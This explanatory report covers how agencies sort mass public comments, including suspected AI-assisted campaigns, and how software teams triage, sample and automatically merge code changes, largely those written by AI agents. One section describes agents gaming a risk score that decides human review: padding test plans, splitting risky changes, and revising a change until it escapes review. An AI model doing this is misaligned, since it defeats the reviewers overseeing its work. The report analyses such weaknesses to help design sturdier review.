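Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*a*| is the length of *a* when drawn as an arrow. A simple embedding might have only two numbers, one for how much a letter is about the deadline and one for how much it is about cost. If a short letter scores (4, 1) and a longer one scores (8, 2), their similarity is 1 because they have the same mix of subjects. A third letter, mostly about cost, scores (1, 4), and its similarity to the first is 8/17, or 0.47. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which don't have such clear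 labels.

In the two-number version, a letter that calls the deadline too short and one that calls it too generous may land close together because both are about the deadline. Better models separate them more reliably, but finer distinctions are harder. For example, one utility may say that two years is too short because installers have a waiting list, while another says it is too short because the town must first vote on borrowing the money. Both comments fit under "deadline too short", but they need different replies, because more installers would not help the second town.

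This makes reading only one letter from each group less reliable. One letter is enough when they are all identical, but when they are only similar in meaning, the reader learns what they have in common and misses a new fact in the 4,000th letter. An agency can ask a model to list every factual claim in the group that is missing from the chosen letter, which serves the same purpose as the extra 40 words in text matching. Staff then read the list and go back to the letters behind any claims that look new.

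It is also better to have too many groups than too few. If the software splits one argument into three groups, someone spends a few extra minutes noticing the repetition, but the agency may never answer an argument that the software merged with a different one.

Even good grouping by meaning can't show whether comments came from an organized campaign, as identical text used to. A docket with 20,000 copies of one letter obviously contains a campaign. If the letters share an argument but no wording, they might come from one consultant or from 20,000 homeowners writing independently. The difference matters little to a federal agency's legal duty, since it must answer the argument either way, but it matters a great deal to officials trying to judge public opinion.

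### Suspected AI campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator voted on rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign, which he ran through a company called CiviClick, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* report.

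That headline goes beyond what has been established. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign. He confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. An environmental campaigner quoted by Takemura doubts the denial, and nobody has published evidence that settles whether the campaign used AI.

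The evidence of false names is stronger. The regulator's staff found several messages from one CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Three out of five is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the other 20,000, because the Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88% and the few who replied may not be typical. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, in which case about 4% of them agreed to send something.

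It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly had an influence. But the consultant said that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules.

A smaller case near San Francisco is in some ways more worrying. The local air regulator was considering whether to delay a rule on replacing gas water heaters, and dozens of emails urged it to study the costs first. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of them came from a software company that uses AI and was working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. Again, the reports do not show that AI wrote the emails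 or that the emails caused the recommendation. One person can read 85 emails in an afternoon, so grouping them would have saved almost no time. The regulator needed to know whether the senders were real, because 85 emails look like the views of many local residents when few people normally comment.

Officials elsewhere have similar suspicions. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving floods of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. People misused names in these cases much as they did in 2017. AI use is plausible in all of these cases but has not been proven in any, as one would expect if AI-written letters are hard to recognise.

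### The comment counter at regulations.gov

People commenting on regulations.gov used to be able to inflate a docket's comment count by entering a false number. Anyone who uploaded an attachment saw a question about whether it combined several people's comments, and a box for the number. The site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the displayed total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this on a land-management docket, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

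They had become suspicious of a White House proposal on federal grants. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on it as a sign of public interest. The agency had posted about 164,000, which is still an enormous number but about a third of the reported figure.

| Docket | Comments received, according to the site | Comments posted | Probable reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries on the form |
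| Land management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own test |
| Maintenance of one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Inflated entries on the form |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | One posted letter stands for each mass campaign |

Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated the Airbus figure, but they can't think of another explanation. They also compared the two counts for 300 randomly chosen proposals and found that most matched closely. The EPA's counts differ for a legitimate reason, which is that it posted 47 letters on that rule as representatives of mass campaigns, in line with the 2021 recommendations.

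GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Six days later it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones, but it has not corrected the old totals. The new count is harder to fake. However, a petition with 50,000 signatures in one file now presumably adds one to the total, while 50,000 copies of the same letter add 50,000. So campaigns that want a big number have a reason to send separate letters, the opposite of what the Conference recommended.

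Marcum and Paine found that federal agencies on regulations.gov published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of the increase comes from a few dockets with very large responses, which are becoming more common, rather than from agencies opening more dockets. An agency may go years without needing to group comments and then have to group 100,000 in one summer.

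### AI tools that read comments

Agencies have also begun to use AI to read comments. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. Sentiment is an odd place to start because it produces a count of support and opposition, which the Act doesn't require, and a model can correctly mark a letter as "opposed" but miss the fact in it that the agency has to answer.

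The UK government has tested a tool called Consult, which finds the main themes in responses to a public consultation and assigns each response to them. In 2025 the government ran it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and reported nearly the same results as officials had reached by hand. This is encouraging for learning what most people wrote about. But because a theme is something many responses share, the tool could closely match officials on themes and still miss a fact that appears in only one response.

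For a US agency, the more useful measure is the share of significant points that the tool finds, and the required share is very high. Suppose a docket contains 20 significant points, each in only one comment, and the tool has a 5% chance of missing each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each significant point, it still has an 18% chance of missing at least one of 20. Human readers miss points too, especially after hundreds of letters about the same rule, so the tool may well be an improvement. To find out, an agency can add comments with known significant points to a copy of an old docket and count how many the tool and the staff each find, much as software teams plant defects to test their reviews. Staff could also read some comments without seeing the tool's labels, to look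 for points that both missed.

A missed point is also more likely to come to light than a missed bug, because the person who made the point knows she made it, can search the final rule for an answer, and may have a lawyer. Former federal officials quoted in the Bloomberg report warn that courts could overturn rules that agencies made with AI, because the law requires reasoned decisions and it is generally impossible to trace how an AI system reached its conclusions. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, Skerry writes that an agency may have to explain to a court how developers designed and adjusted the tool, how staff prompted it, and how they checked its output.

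The model's opacity may matter less than these warnings suggest if the tool only sorts letters. A court can check whether the preamble answers the significant points, and an agency whose staff read the comments can give its own reasons. The agency would be in a much weaker position if a model had also decided which points were significant, or had written the replies without anyone checking them against the letters.

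Official advice on this is some way off. In April 2026 the Conference announced a new project on how agencies process comments, including their use of AI. Its consultants will take part in a full meeting of the Conference in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October the Conference asked the public how agencies should handle public comments, with replies due by 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*.

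## Sorting changes by risk

Unlike an agency, which has to look for significant points in every comment, a software team can decide that some changes need less attention than others. Triage means sorting submissions by expected risk or value to decide which get human attention. It could help the invented organisation a lot, because its reviewers spend nearly all their time on the 9,980 of its 10,000 monthly changes that would not cause an incident, although the other 20 are hard to identify in advance.

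*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta uses on a very large scale to sort changes by risk. RADAR merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to people. Within a year, the lines of code per human-merged change had risen by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, which implies that each developer was producing about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

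### Predicting which changes cause incidents

RADAR relies on a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm. Meta developed the score to relax its code freezes, periods when developers could not merge changes in case they caused an outage, such as the week of Black Friday. Later, experts listed the most important parts of the code, and only changes to those parts needed special permission. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) checked these lists against past incidents. The lists would have flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38.5% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model that flagged the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%.

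That model used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a change (*x₁*, *x₂* and so on) and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The most informative fact was whether the change touched a file involved in an earlier incident, followed by whether it touched core functions and how many lines it changed. Some weights looked perverse. For example, changes with more reviewers had higher predicted risk, probably because engineers already ask more people to look at dangerous code. Meta replaced such facts with others that predicted risk about as well, so that the score would not seem to discourage review.

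A regression on facts like these can't read the code. It may flag a change that only adds explanatory comments, which cannot cause an outage, because the file has a bad history. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, therefore trained language models on the title, test plan and code of past changes. The models learned to output 1 for a change that had caused an incident and 0 for any other, and the probability of a 1 became the risk score. The researchers then tested the models on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents:

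| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The training data contained 1,981 changes that had caused incidents. The invented organisation has 20 such changes a month, so it would need more than eight years to collect as many. It could start with a simpler model. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites work in which a text-search method that needs little computation remained competitive with more complex methods.

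In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) had only 149 incident-causing changes from Amazon Prime Video to work with. Their best model on this data caught 79% of them, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. These results can't be compared fairly with Meta's, which were much weaker. About 5% of the changes in the Prime Video data were risky, compared with 0.2% at Meta. Kurup and colleagues also tested their model by repeatedly splitting one set of changes, which usually lets a model learn from changes made after the ones it has to judge. Meta tested its models only on changes made after the ones they had learned from.

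Kurup and colleagues also found that code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed. Letting every small change skip review would therefore be poor triage. Prime Video intends to use its model only to flag changes for people to examine, whereas RADAR also uses a low score as a reason to skip human review.

### What RADAR does with a change

Suppose an AI agent at Meta deletes a function that no other code uses. RADAR first determines whether a person or an automated source made the change, and which one. This change came from a runbook, a saved set of instructions that Meta's coding agent follows for one type of task. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. Each runbook also has a daily cap, between 10 and 2,000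 changes, to keep it from flooding the system. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

How much 60 days without an incident proves depends on the number of changes. If a runbook has merged *n* changes without an incident, its true incident rate *r* could, with 95% confidence, be as high as the value that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately r = 3/n

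A runbook that merges 10 changes a day will have merged 600 in 60 days, so its incident rate could still be as high as 0.5%, more than twice the average for all changes at Meta. For a runbook that merges 2,000 a day, that upper limit is 0.0025%. Meta can learn more about a small runbook from its reverts and rejections, which are more common than incidents.

Next, RADAR excludes sensitive code, including open-source code, code covered by US rules on financial reporting, and anything that requires additional reviews. It then compares the risk score with a threshold that depends on the source:

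| Who or what made the change | Risk score required | Main additional conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always makes the same edit | None | People approve the transformation once |
| Runbook on the trusted list | Safest 50% | 60-day record and daily cap |
| Other runbook | Safest 20% | 60-day record and daily cap |
| Person | Safest 5% | Rules on the author's role and on-call duties, and on the files changed |

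A program that renames a function everywhere needs only one approval because it makes the same change each time. When a language model writes the edits, each one can be different, so RADAR checks them individually. The risk score thresholds are defaults that groups within Meta can change. One group effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the next step.

In that step, an AI reviewer checks the code for safe types of change, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors, security flaws or major restructuring. To approve the change, it must classify every part as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a human.

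RADAR also applies deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same change. For changes by people, for example, the automated builds and tests must be in an acceptable state. An automated change that passes everything merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. When a person's change passes everything, they can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, they can merge it without any review.

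### Safer changes or better review

By the time of the paper, in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed.

The low rates do not show that automated review is as good as human review. RADAR selects changes that it predicts are safe, and those would have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the half of changes that their best model rated safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's, even though all the changes had gone through Meta's normal process, including review by colleagues. RADAR also applies stricter thresholds to many sources, leaves out sensitive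 code and rejects any change in which the AI reviewer flags a risk. Selection could plausibly account for RADAR's entire advantage, even if RADAR were worse than people at finding defects.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. They add in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents, apparently concluding that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The experts' examination comes closer to the right question, but it depends on their judgement after the fact.

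A fair test would randomly assign half of the changes RADAR approves to thorough human review before merging and let the rest merge as usual. After six months, Meta could compare incidents and reverts between the two groups and count the defects that reviewers caught.

Such a test would have to be large. According to Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, about two in 1,000 changes at Meta cause outages. One-fiftieth of that rate is four in 100,000. If human review halved this lower rate, Meta would need about 1.1 million changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would take roughly five months at RADAR's peak rate of 25,000 reviews a day, if RADAR kept approving about 60% of the changes it reviewed. A difference in reverts would be detectable much sooner.

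Meta could also learn from its existing records. It raised one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety did not suffer. But they give revert and incident rates only for all RADAR-reviewed changes combined. The informative changes are those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, since people presumably reviewed many of them before the switch but not after. Comparing their incident rates before and after would largely remove the effect of selection, though other things may have changed at the same time.

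Meta has run randomised trials of code review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly assigned each to the normal process or to one with an additional reviewer and a warning before merging. In the second group, changes received 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes, while the time from publication to merging rose by less than 0.5%. The researchers did not report incidents for either group. If the risk score worked as well as in the 2024 test, about 80 changes in each group would have caused an incident under the normal process, enough to reveal a large effect.

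### Six harmful changes instead of one

The case for triage doesn't depend on RADAR's incident rate. Triage can be worth using even if every low-risk change merges unchecked, provided the score flags enough of the harmful changes for review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

In the invented organisation, such a score would flag 1,000 changes, as many as the reviewers can check thoroughly, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewers who catch half the harmful changes they check would stop six, compared with one if they reviewed a random tenth of all changes. Triage would prevent five more incidents a month with the same 750 hours of work. Fourteen harmful changes would still get through, six because reviewers missed them and eight because nobody reviewed them.

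The alternative is to look at all 10,000 changes more quickly. Let *c* be the share of harmful changes that the score catches, *d* the detection rate of a thorough review and *h* that of a hurried one. Triage stops 20 × *c* × *d* harmful changes and hurried review stops 20 × *h*, so triage does better if

h < c × d

With *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5, the limit is 30%. Reviewing everything becomes the worse choice once overload has pushed the detection rate from 50% to below 30%. The 60% is only an illustration, however, and Liu and colleagues still give "over 40%" as the result for the riskiest tenth. The limit is lower for weaker scores:

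| How the organisation chooses 1,000 changes | Harmful changes reviewed | Harmful changes stopped | Reviewing everything is worse if its detection rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| Meta's regression model | 5.6 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Meta's best language model in 2024 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 21% |
| The score in the illustration | 12 | 6 | 30% |

If the chance of finding a defect builds up steadily during a review, a 4.5-minute review has a detection rate of 6.7%. That is better than random selection but worse than all three scores. To reach 30%, reviewers would need about 23 minutes per change, five times as long as they have.

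Risky changes tend to be longer. If the flagged changes took 90 minutes each, reviewers could check only the riskiest 500. With Meta's 2024 language model, they would see 5.2 harmful changes and stop 2.6. But harmful changes would be more common among those they reviewed, which may help because people tend to overlook rare targets. In the illustration, 1.2% of the flagged changes are harmful, six times the usual share.

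Even so, 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, so reviewers may stop taking the warnings seriously. Liu and colleagues tried to make the warnings more useful by highlighting the passages that most influenced the score. In changes that had caused outages, the top two passages included the faulty lines 54% of the time and made up about a quarter of the change. Engineers who left feedback gave 48 negative responses and 7 positive ones. Some complained that the tool highlighted tests or routine code.

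### New kinds of harm

A risk score is based on past incidents, so it is least reliable for problems that have not happened before. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) trained a bug detector on security vulnerabilities from 2012 to 2014. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of real bugs it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was above 0.8 out of 1 on code from the same period but below 0.3 on code from 2015 to 2023. Even a familiar mistake, such as releasing the same memory twice, can take a new form. In one 2023 case, this could happen because two parts of a program were running at once.

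New code can look safer than it is. In the model by Mockus and colleagues, predicted risk was lower for changes that touched only new or recent files. A refund service that an agent wrote this week has no history of incidents, however risky it is. The score may also not cover some kinds of change. Configuration changes are another large source of incidents at Meta, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), and the company had to build separate models for them.

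Retraining the model regularly helps, but successful triage can spoil the training data. Suppose the model flags a change to the login code, and a reviewer finds a flaw and has it fixed. The change then causes no incident, so the next version of the model is trained to rate similar changes as safe. The organisation can avoid this by also labelling a change as harmful when a reviewer finds a serious defect in it. It should also send changes to payments, logins and customer data to a human reviewer whatever their score, and check a random sample of the changes rated safe.

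### Authors who learn the rules

When developers see a risk score, they try to lower it, which is partly the purpose of showing it. Meta's review tool suggests ways to do so, such as writing a fuller test plan, making a smaller change or adding a second reviewer. In the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, the share of changes that ended up below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher with the additional reviewer and warning. Some of those changes probably did become safer. But the trial measured risk by the model's own scores, so the result would look the same if developers had only learned how to lower the scores without making their changes safer.

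Writing a longer test plan is an easy way to lower a change's risk score without making the change safer. In the earlier regression model, longer plans went with lower risk, presumably because careful authors wrote more. But an agent can produce a page of test plan in seconds for a change that nobody has tested, and length is then very weak evidence of low risk. An author can also split a risky change into five pieces that each fall below the threshold, although customers who receive all five face the same risk as before.

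Agents could make this worse without anyone intending to cheat. If a developer tells an agent to revise a change until it no longer needs human review, the agent will keep trying versions, and some may pass because of errors in the score. The organisation can check for this by comparing changes that were always below the threshold with those that dropped below it after revision. If the second group causes more incidents, authors are lowering the scores more than the risk. The organisation could also score the pieces of a split change together and keep the first score on record.

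### Changes that are harmful together

RADAR judges changes one at a time, but Mockus and colleagues note that many software defects come from unanticipated interactions. Suppose one agent removes a check for negative gift-card balances because the web form already rejects them. On the same day, another agent adds a way to import balances from a spreadsheet without using the form. Each change makes sense and passes its tests, but after both merge, a typing error in a spreadsheet can create a negative balance that the shop's code no longer catches.

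The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. A thousand changes a month form about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. Nearly all of these pairs involve unrelated code, but if one in 10 million caused an incident, the organisation would go from one such incident every 20 months to five a month. It would be hard to train the score on these incidents because the records usually attribute each one to a single change. Adams and colleagues warn that the cause can be hard to identify when several changes merge close together.

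Human reviewers would miss many of these problems too, because they also look at one change at a time. More useful protections are tests on the combined code, a gradual release that the team can stop, and an occasional review of everything that has changed in one part of the system. Triage does remove one chance to catch these problems. A developer who reviews most changes to the gift-card code might remember the first change when the second arrives, but not if both merged without her seeing them.

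### Known authors and unknown code

Reviewers triage informally when they look harder at a stranger's change than at one from a colleague who has maintained the code for years. That is reasonable if the colleague wrote the change herself. Her record shows how well she understands the code, but it reveals less about a change that she asked an agent to write and may only have skimmed.

Many reviewers seem to have adjusted already. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked the 239 participants from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* to compare how they judge human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% had less initial trust in AI-written changes, and respondents gave less weight to the author's record and familiarity with the code when judging them. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written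 one. These are survey answers, though, and an overloaded reviewer may still approve a trusted colleague's change after a glance.

Risk scores and rules can both treat the number of changes an author has made as a sign of experience. One version of Meta's regression model used the number of changes an author had merged. Under RADAR's rules, people outside the usual engineering roles can qualify for automated review if they have made more than ten changes in the past year. This was sensible when changes took days to write, but the count is a weaker sign of experience now that a beginner with an agent can make ten changes in an afternoon.

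Sending all AI-written changes to human reviewers would not solve this. At some companies, most changes are now AI-written, and they are hard to identify if authors don't say so. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested detectors on agents absent from their training data. One detector, using a threshold chosen on agents it had been trained on, found only 0.5% of the changes by Anthropic's Claude Code. AI authorship is also not a reliable sign of risk. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, although people may have given it easier tasks.

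RADAR's 60-day records avoid part of the problem because each covers one runbook's results on one narrow task. But those results also depend on the model that carries out the runbook. If Meta replaces the model, the record covers only the old model's work, so it would be safer to lower the runbook's daily cap until the new model has its own record.

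## Reviewing a random sample

Even with a good risk score, most changes merge without human review. In the invented organisation, reviewers check the 1,000 riskiest changes each month, and the other 9,000 merge unchecked, including 8 that would cause an incident. The organisation could pick a few hundred of those 9,000 at random and review them thoroughly. A large enough sample gives a good estimate of how much harm is getting through and may make authors somewhat more careful, but it stops very few harmful changes.

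### What 300 reviews can find

If a share *p* of changes is harmful, a randomly chosen change is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that a sample contains at least one harmful change is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 8 of 9,000 changes are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 23% chance of containing at least one of them. The sample contains 0.27 harmful changes on average, so reviewers who detect half of them find 0.13 each month, or one every seven or eight months.

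So in most months the reviewers find nothing. As with a runbook's clean record, if *n* reviews find no harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful changes is below about 3/*n*. For 300 reviews, that limit is 1%. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they should also ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Reviewers who miss half of the harmful changes learn only as much from 300 reviews as perfect reviewers would from 150, which raises the limit to 2%. Even if they find nothing in a month, the 9,000 changes could still include 180 harmful ones.

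A random sample must be very large to be likely to catch a rare defect. If a defect occurs once in 1,000 changes, reviewers must check 2,995 changes for a 95% chance of finding at least one instance, assuming they never miss it. If they miss it half of the time, they must check about 5,990. Checking that many would take the invented organisation's entire reviewing capacity for six months.

More common problems are much easier to measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate. If reviewers confirm faults in 15 of 300 sampled changes, or 5%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.1% to 8.1%, which is precise enough to notice if the rate later doubles.

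The precision of an estimate depends on how many changes people review and very little on how many the organisation merges. A sample of 3,000 gives almost as good an estimate for 900,000 changes as for 90,000, so sampling is attractive when output is growing fast. But the chance of catching a particular harmful change depends on the share reviewed. A 5% sample includes that change one time in 20, and reviewers detect it half the time when it is included, so sampling stops it only 2.5% of the time.

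The 300 reviews also take 225 hours, which the invented organisation would otherwise spend reviewing flagged changes. If it reviewed 300 fewer typical flagged changes, about 1.8 more harmful changes would get through each month, while reviewing the random sample would stop 0.13. The loss would be smaller if it skipped the flagged changes with the lowest scores. Either way, it would gain information, but incidents would probably rise slightly at first.

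### One cervical smear in ten

Many medical laboratories used to re-check a random 10% of the cervical smears that a first reader had called normal. *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade* (Amaral, Santos and colleagues, 2003) compared this with a one-minute review of every smear at a Brazilian university laboratory. Specialists examined 2,750 smears that the first reader had called normal and found that 84 were abnormal. The random sample included 12 of the 84, and the reader who re-checked it recognised six. Another reader, who did the one-minute reviews, found 62 of the 84 and raised 36 false alarms.

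A year-long study of 6,135 smears by Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, also tested re-checks of smears from patients at higher clinical risk:

| Method | Missed cases found by Amaral and colleagues | Missed cases found by Tavares and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-check of a random 10% | 6 | 7 |
| Full re-check of higher-risk patients | Not tested | 32 |
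| Quick look at every smear | 62 | 132 |

In the second study, the quick look and the risk-based re-check each took twice as long as the random one. Per hour, choosing by risk found more than twice as many missed cases as choosing at random, and the quick look found about nine times as many. *Technological advances*, a history of screening in Wales, reports that British experts similarly recommended a one-minute re-check of all normal smears over a full re-check of 10% of them.

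These results don't establish that the invented organisation should glance at all its changes instead of sorting them by risk. About 3% of the smears in the first study were abnormal, compared with less than 0.1% of the organisation's unreviewed changes. The readers also had at least 15 years' experience and two months' training in the quick method, and they only had to recognise odd cells. The case against relying on a random sample to catch mistakes applies better to the organisation, because reviewers can't find mistakes in the 90% they don't look at.

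### Correcting for missed defects and false alarms

Second readers also miss things, which makes the first readers look better than they are. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most American laboratories estimated from re-checks that they detected well over 95% of abnormal smears. In large blinded studies, the figure was around 80%. In one trial, second readers caught only 30% of the abnormal smears that first readers had missed, and none of the more serious ones.

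Renshaw and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured rate of misses by the second reader's detection rate. If a re-check suggests that first readers miss 5% of abnormal smears, but re-checkers find only 30% of the misses, the real figure is about 17%. The same correction works for code. If reviewers find *f* harmful changes in a sample of *n* from a total of *N*, and their detection rate is *d*, the estimated number of harmful changes is

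N × f / (n × d)

Planted defects can supply a value for *d*.

False alarms raise the estimate, and they matter more when harm is rare. If a reviewer wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless changes as dangerous, a sample of 300 produces, on average, about three false alarms and 0.13 real finds. A second person therefore has to confirm each flagged change before it counts toward the estimate.

### More reviews where the risk is higher

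A random sample can be more likely to include some changes than others. Financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, in which every pound in the accounts is equally likely to be drawn, so an invoice for £50,000 is 100 times as likely to be checked as one for £500. Similarly, a software team can sample changes to payments or logins more heavily.

Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 unreviewed changes scored just below the threshold for review and contain 4 of the 8 harmful ones. If the organisation uses 200 of its 300 reviews on that group and 100 on the other 8,000 changes, it will find 0.43 harmful changes a month on average, three times as many as before. Using all 300 on the riskier group would raise this to 0.6, but the organisation would learn nothing about the other 8,000.

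A team that mainly wants a good estimate of the total should divide its reviews differently. The estimate is most precise when the number of reviews in each group is proportional to

N √(p(1 − p))

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* its harmful share. Here that means only about 78 reviews in the riskier group and 222 in the rest. The organisation also has to weight what it finds. With the 200–100 split and a detection rate of one half, a harmful change found in the riskier group stands for 10, while one found among the other 8,000 stands for 160. A single find there can change the estimate from reassuring to alarming.

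### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Industrial inspectors often decide whether to accept a whole batch by testing a sample of it. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, traces the method to Harold Dodge and Harry Romig and describes how the US military used it for bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have used them all up, so inspectors tested a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the batch based on the result.

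A sampling plan needs a sample size and a maximum number of defects. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* gives the example of a buyer who wants at least a 90% chance of rejecting any shipment in which 6.5% or more of the microchips are defective. Testing 35 chips and allowing no defects would achieve that, but it would also reject 41% of shipments in which 1.5% of the chips are defective, a rate the buyer considers acceptable. A larger sample that allows a few defects is better at separating good shipments from bad ones.

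Software changes can also come in batches. Suppose an agent proposes 400 changes to replace an outdated function throughout the code. A reviewer checks 40 at random and accepts the batch if she finds no more than one wrong change. If 1% of the changes are wrong, she accepts the batch 95% of the time, and if 10% are wrong, only 7% of the time. But if she overlooks half of the mistakes, she accepts a batch with 10% wrong about 40% of the time. The method is useful when an agent makes the same sort of mistake repeatedly, but it offers almost no protection against one dangerous change among 400.

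Dodge also wanted inspectors to check more when a product mattered more or its recent quality was worse. A team can do this by reviewing every change from an agent until 50 in a row are sound, then a random 1 in 20 until reviewers find a faulty one, and then every change again. If reviewers recognise every fault, they will check about 8% of the changes from an agent that gets 1% wrong, and 91% of those from an agent that gets 10% wrong. In the second case, stopping the agent and fixing whatever is causing the mistakes would take less work.

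### Whether audits make people careful

The best measurements of deterrence come from tax authorities that audit people at random. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) uses data from a British programme covering more than 53,000 tax returns. People reported more tax for five years after an audit, but only if it had found an error. The IFS, a British economic research institute, estimates that an audit recovers £830 on average and that later reporting brings in another £1,230. In the United States, *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues) found that the later gain was at least three times what the audit brought in.

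These figures describe people who had been audited, so they don't show whether the possibility of an audit makes everyone else more honest. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a 2022 paper on how the US tax authority could choose its audits, describes the evidence on deterrence as mixed and notes that there is little evidence on whether taxpayers know their chances of being audited.

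Sampling may also have less effect on code for other reasons. The IFS attributes the later gains to what the tax authority learned about people's incomes, and the effect fades as that information ages. A reviewer who catches a careless change learns much less about what the author's next one should contain. The effect on taxpayers also depends on what they could hide. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* cites American research which found that audits raised reported self-employment income by 7.5% but wages by only 0.4%, presumably because employers report wages separately. Sampling might likewise help most with work that tests and other checks don't cover.

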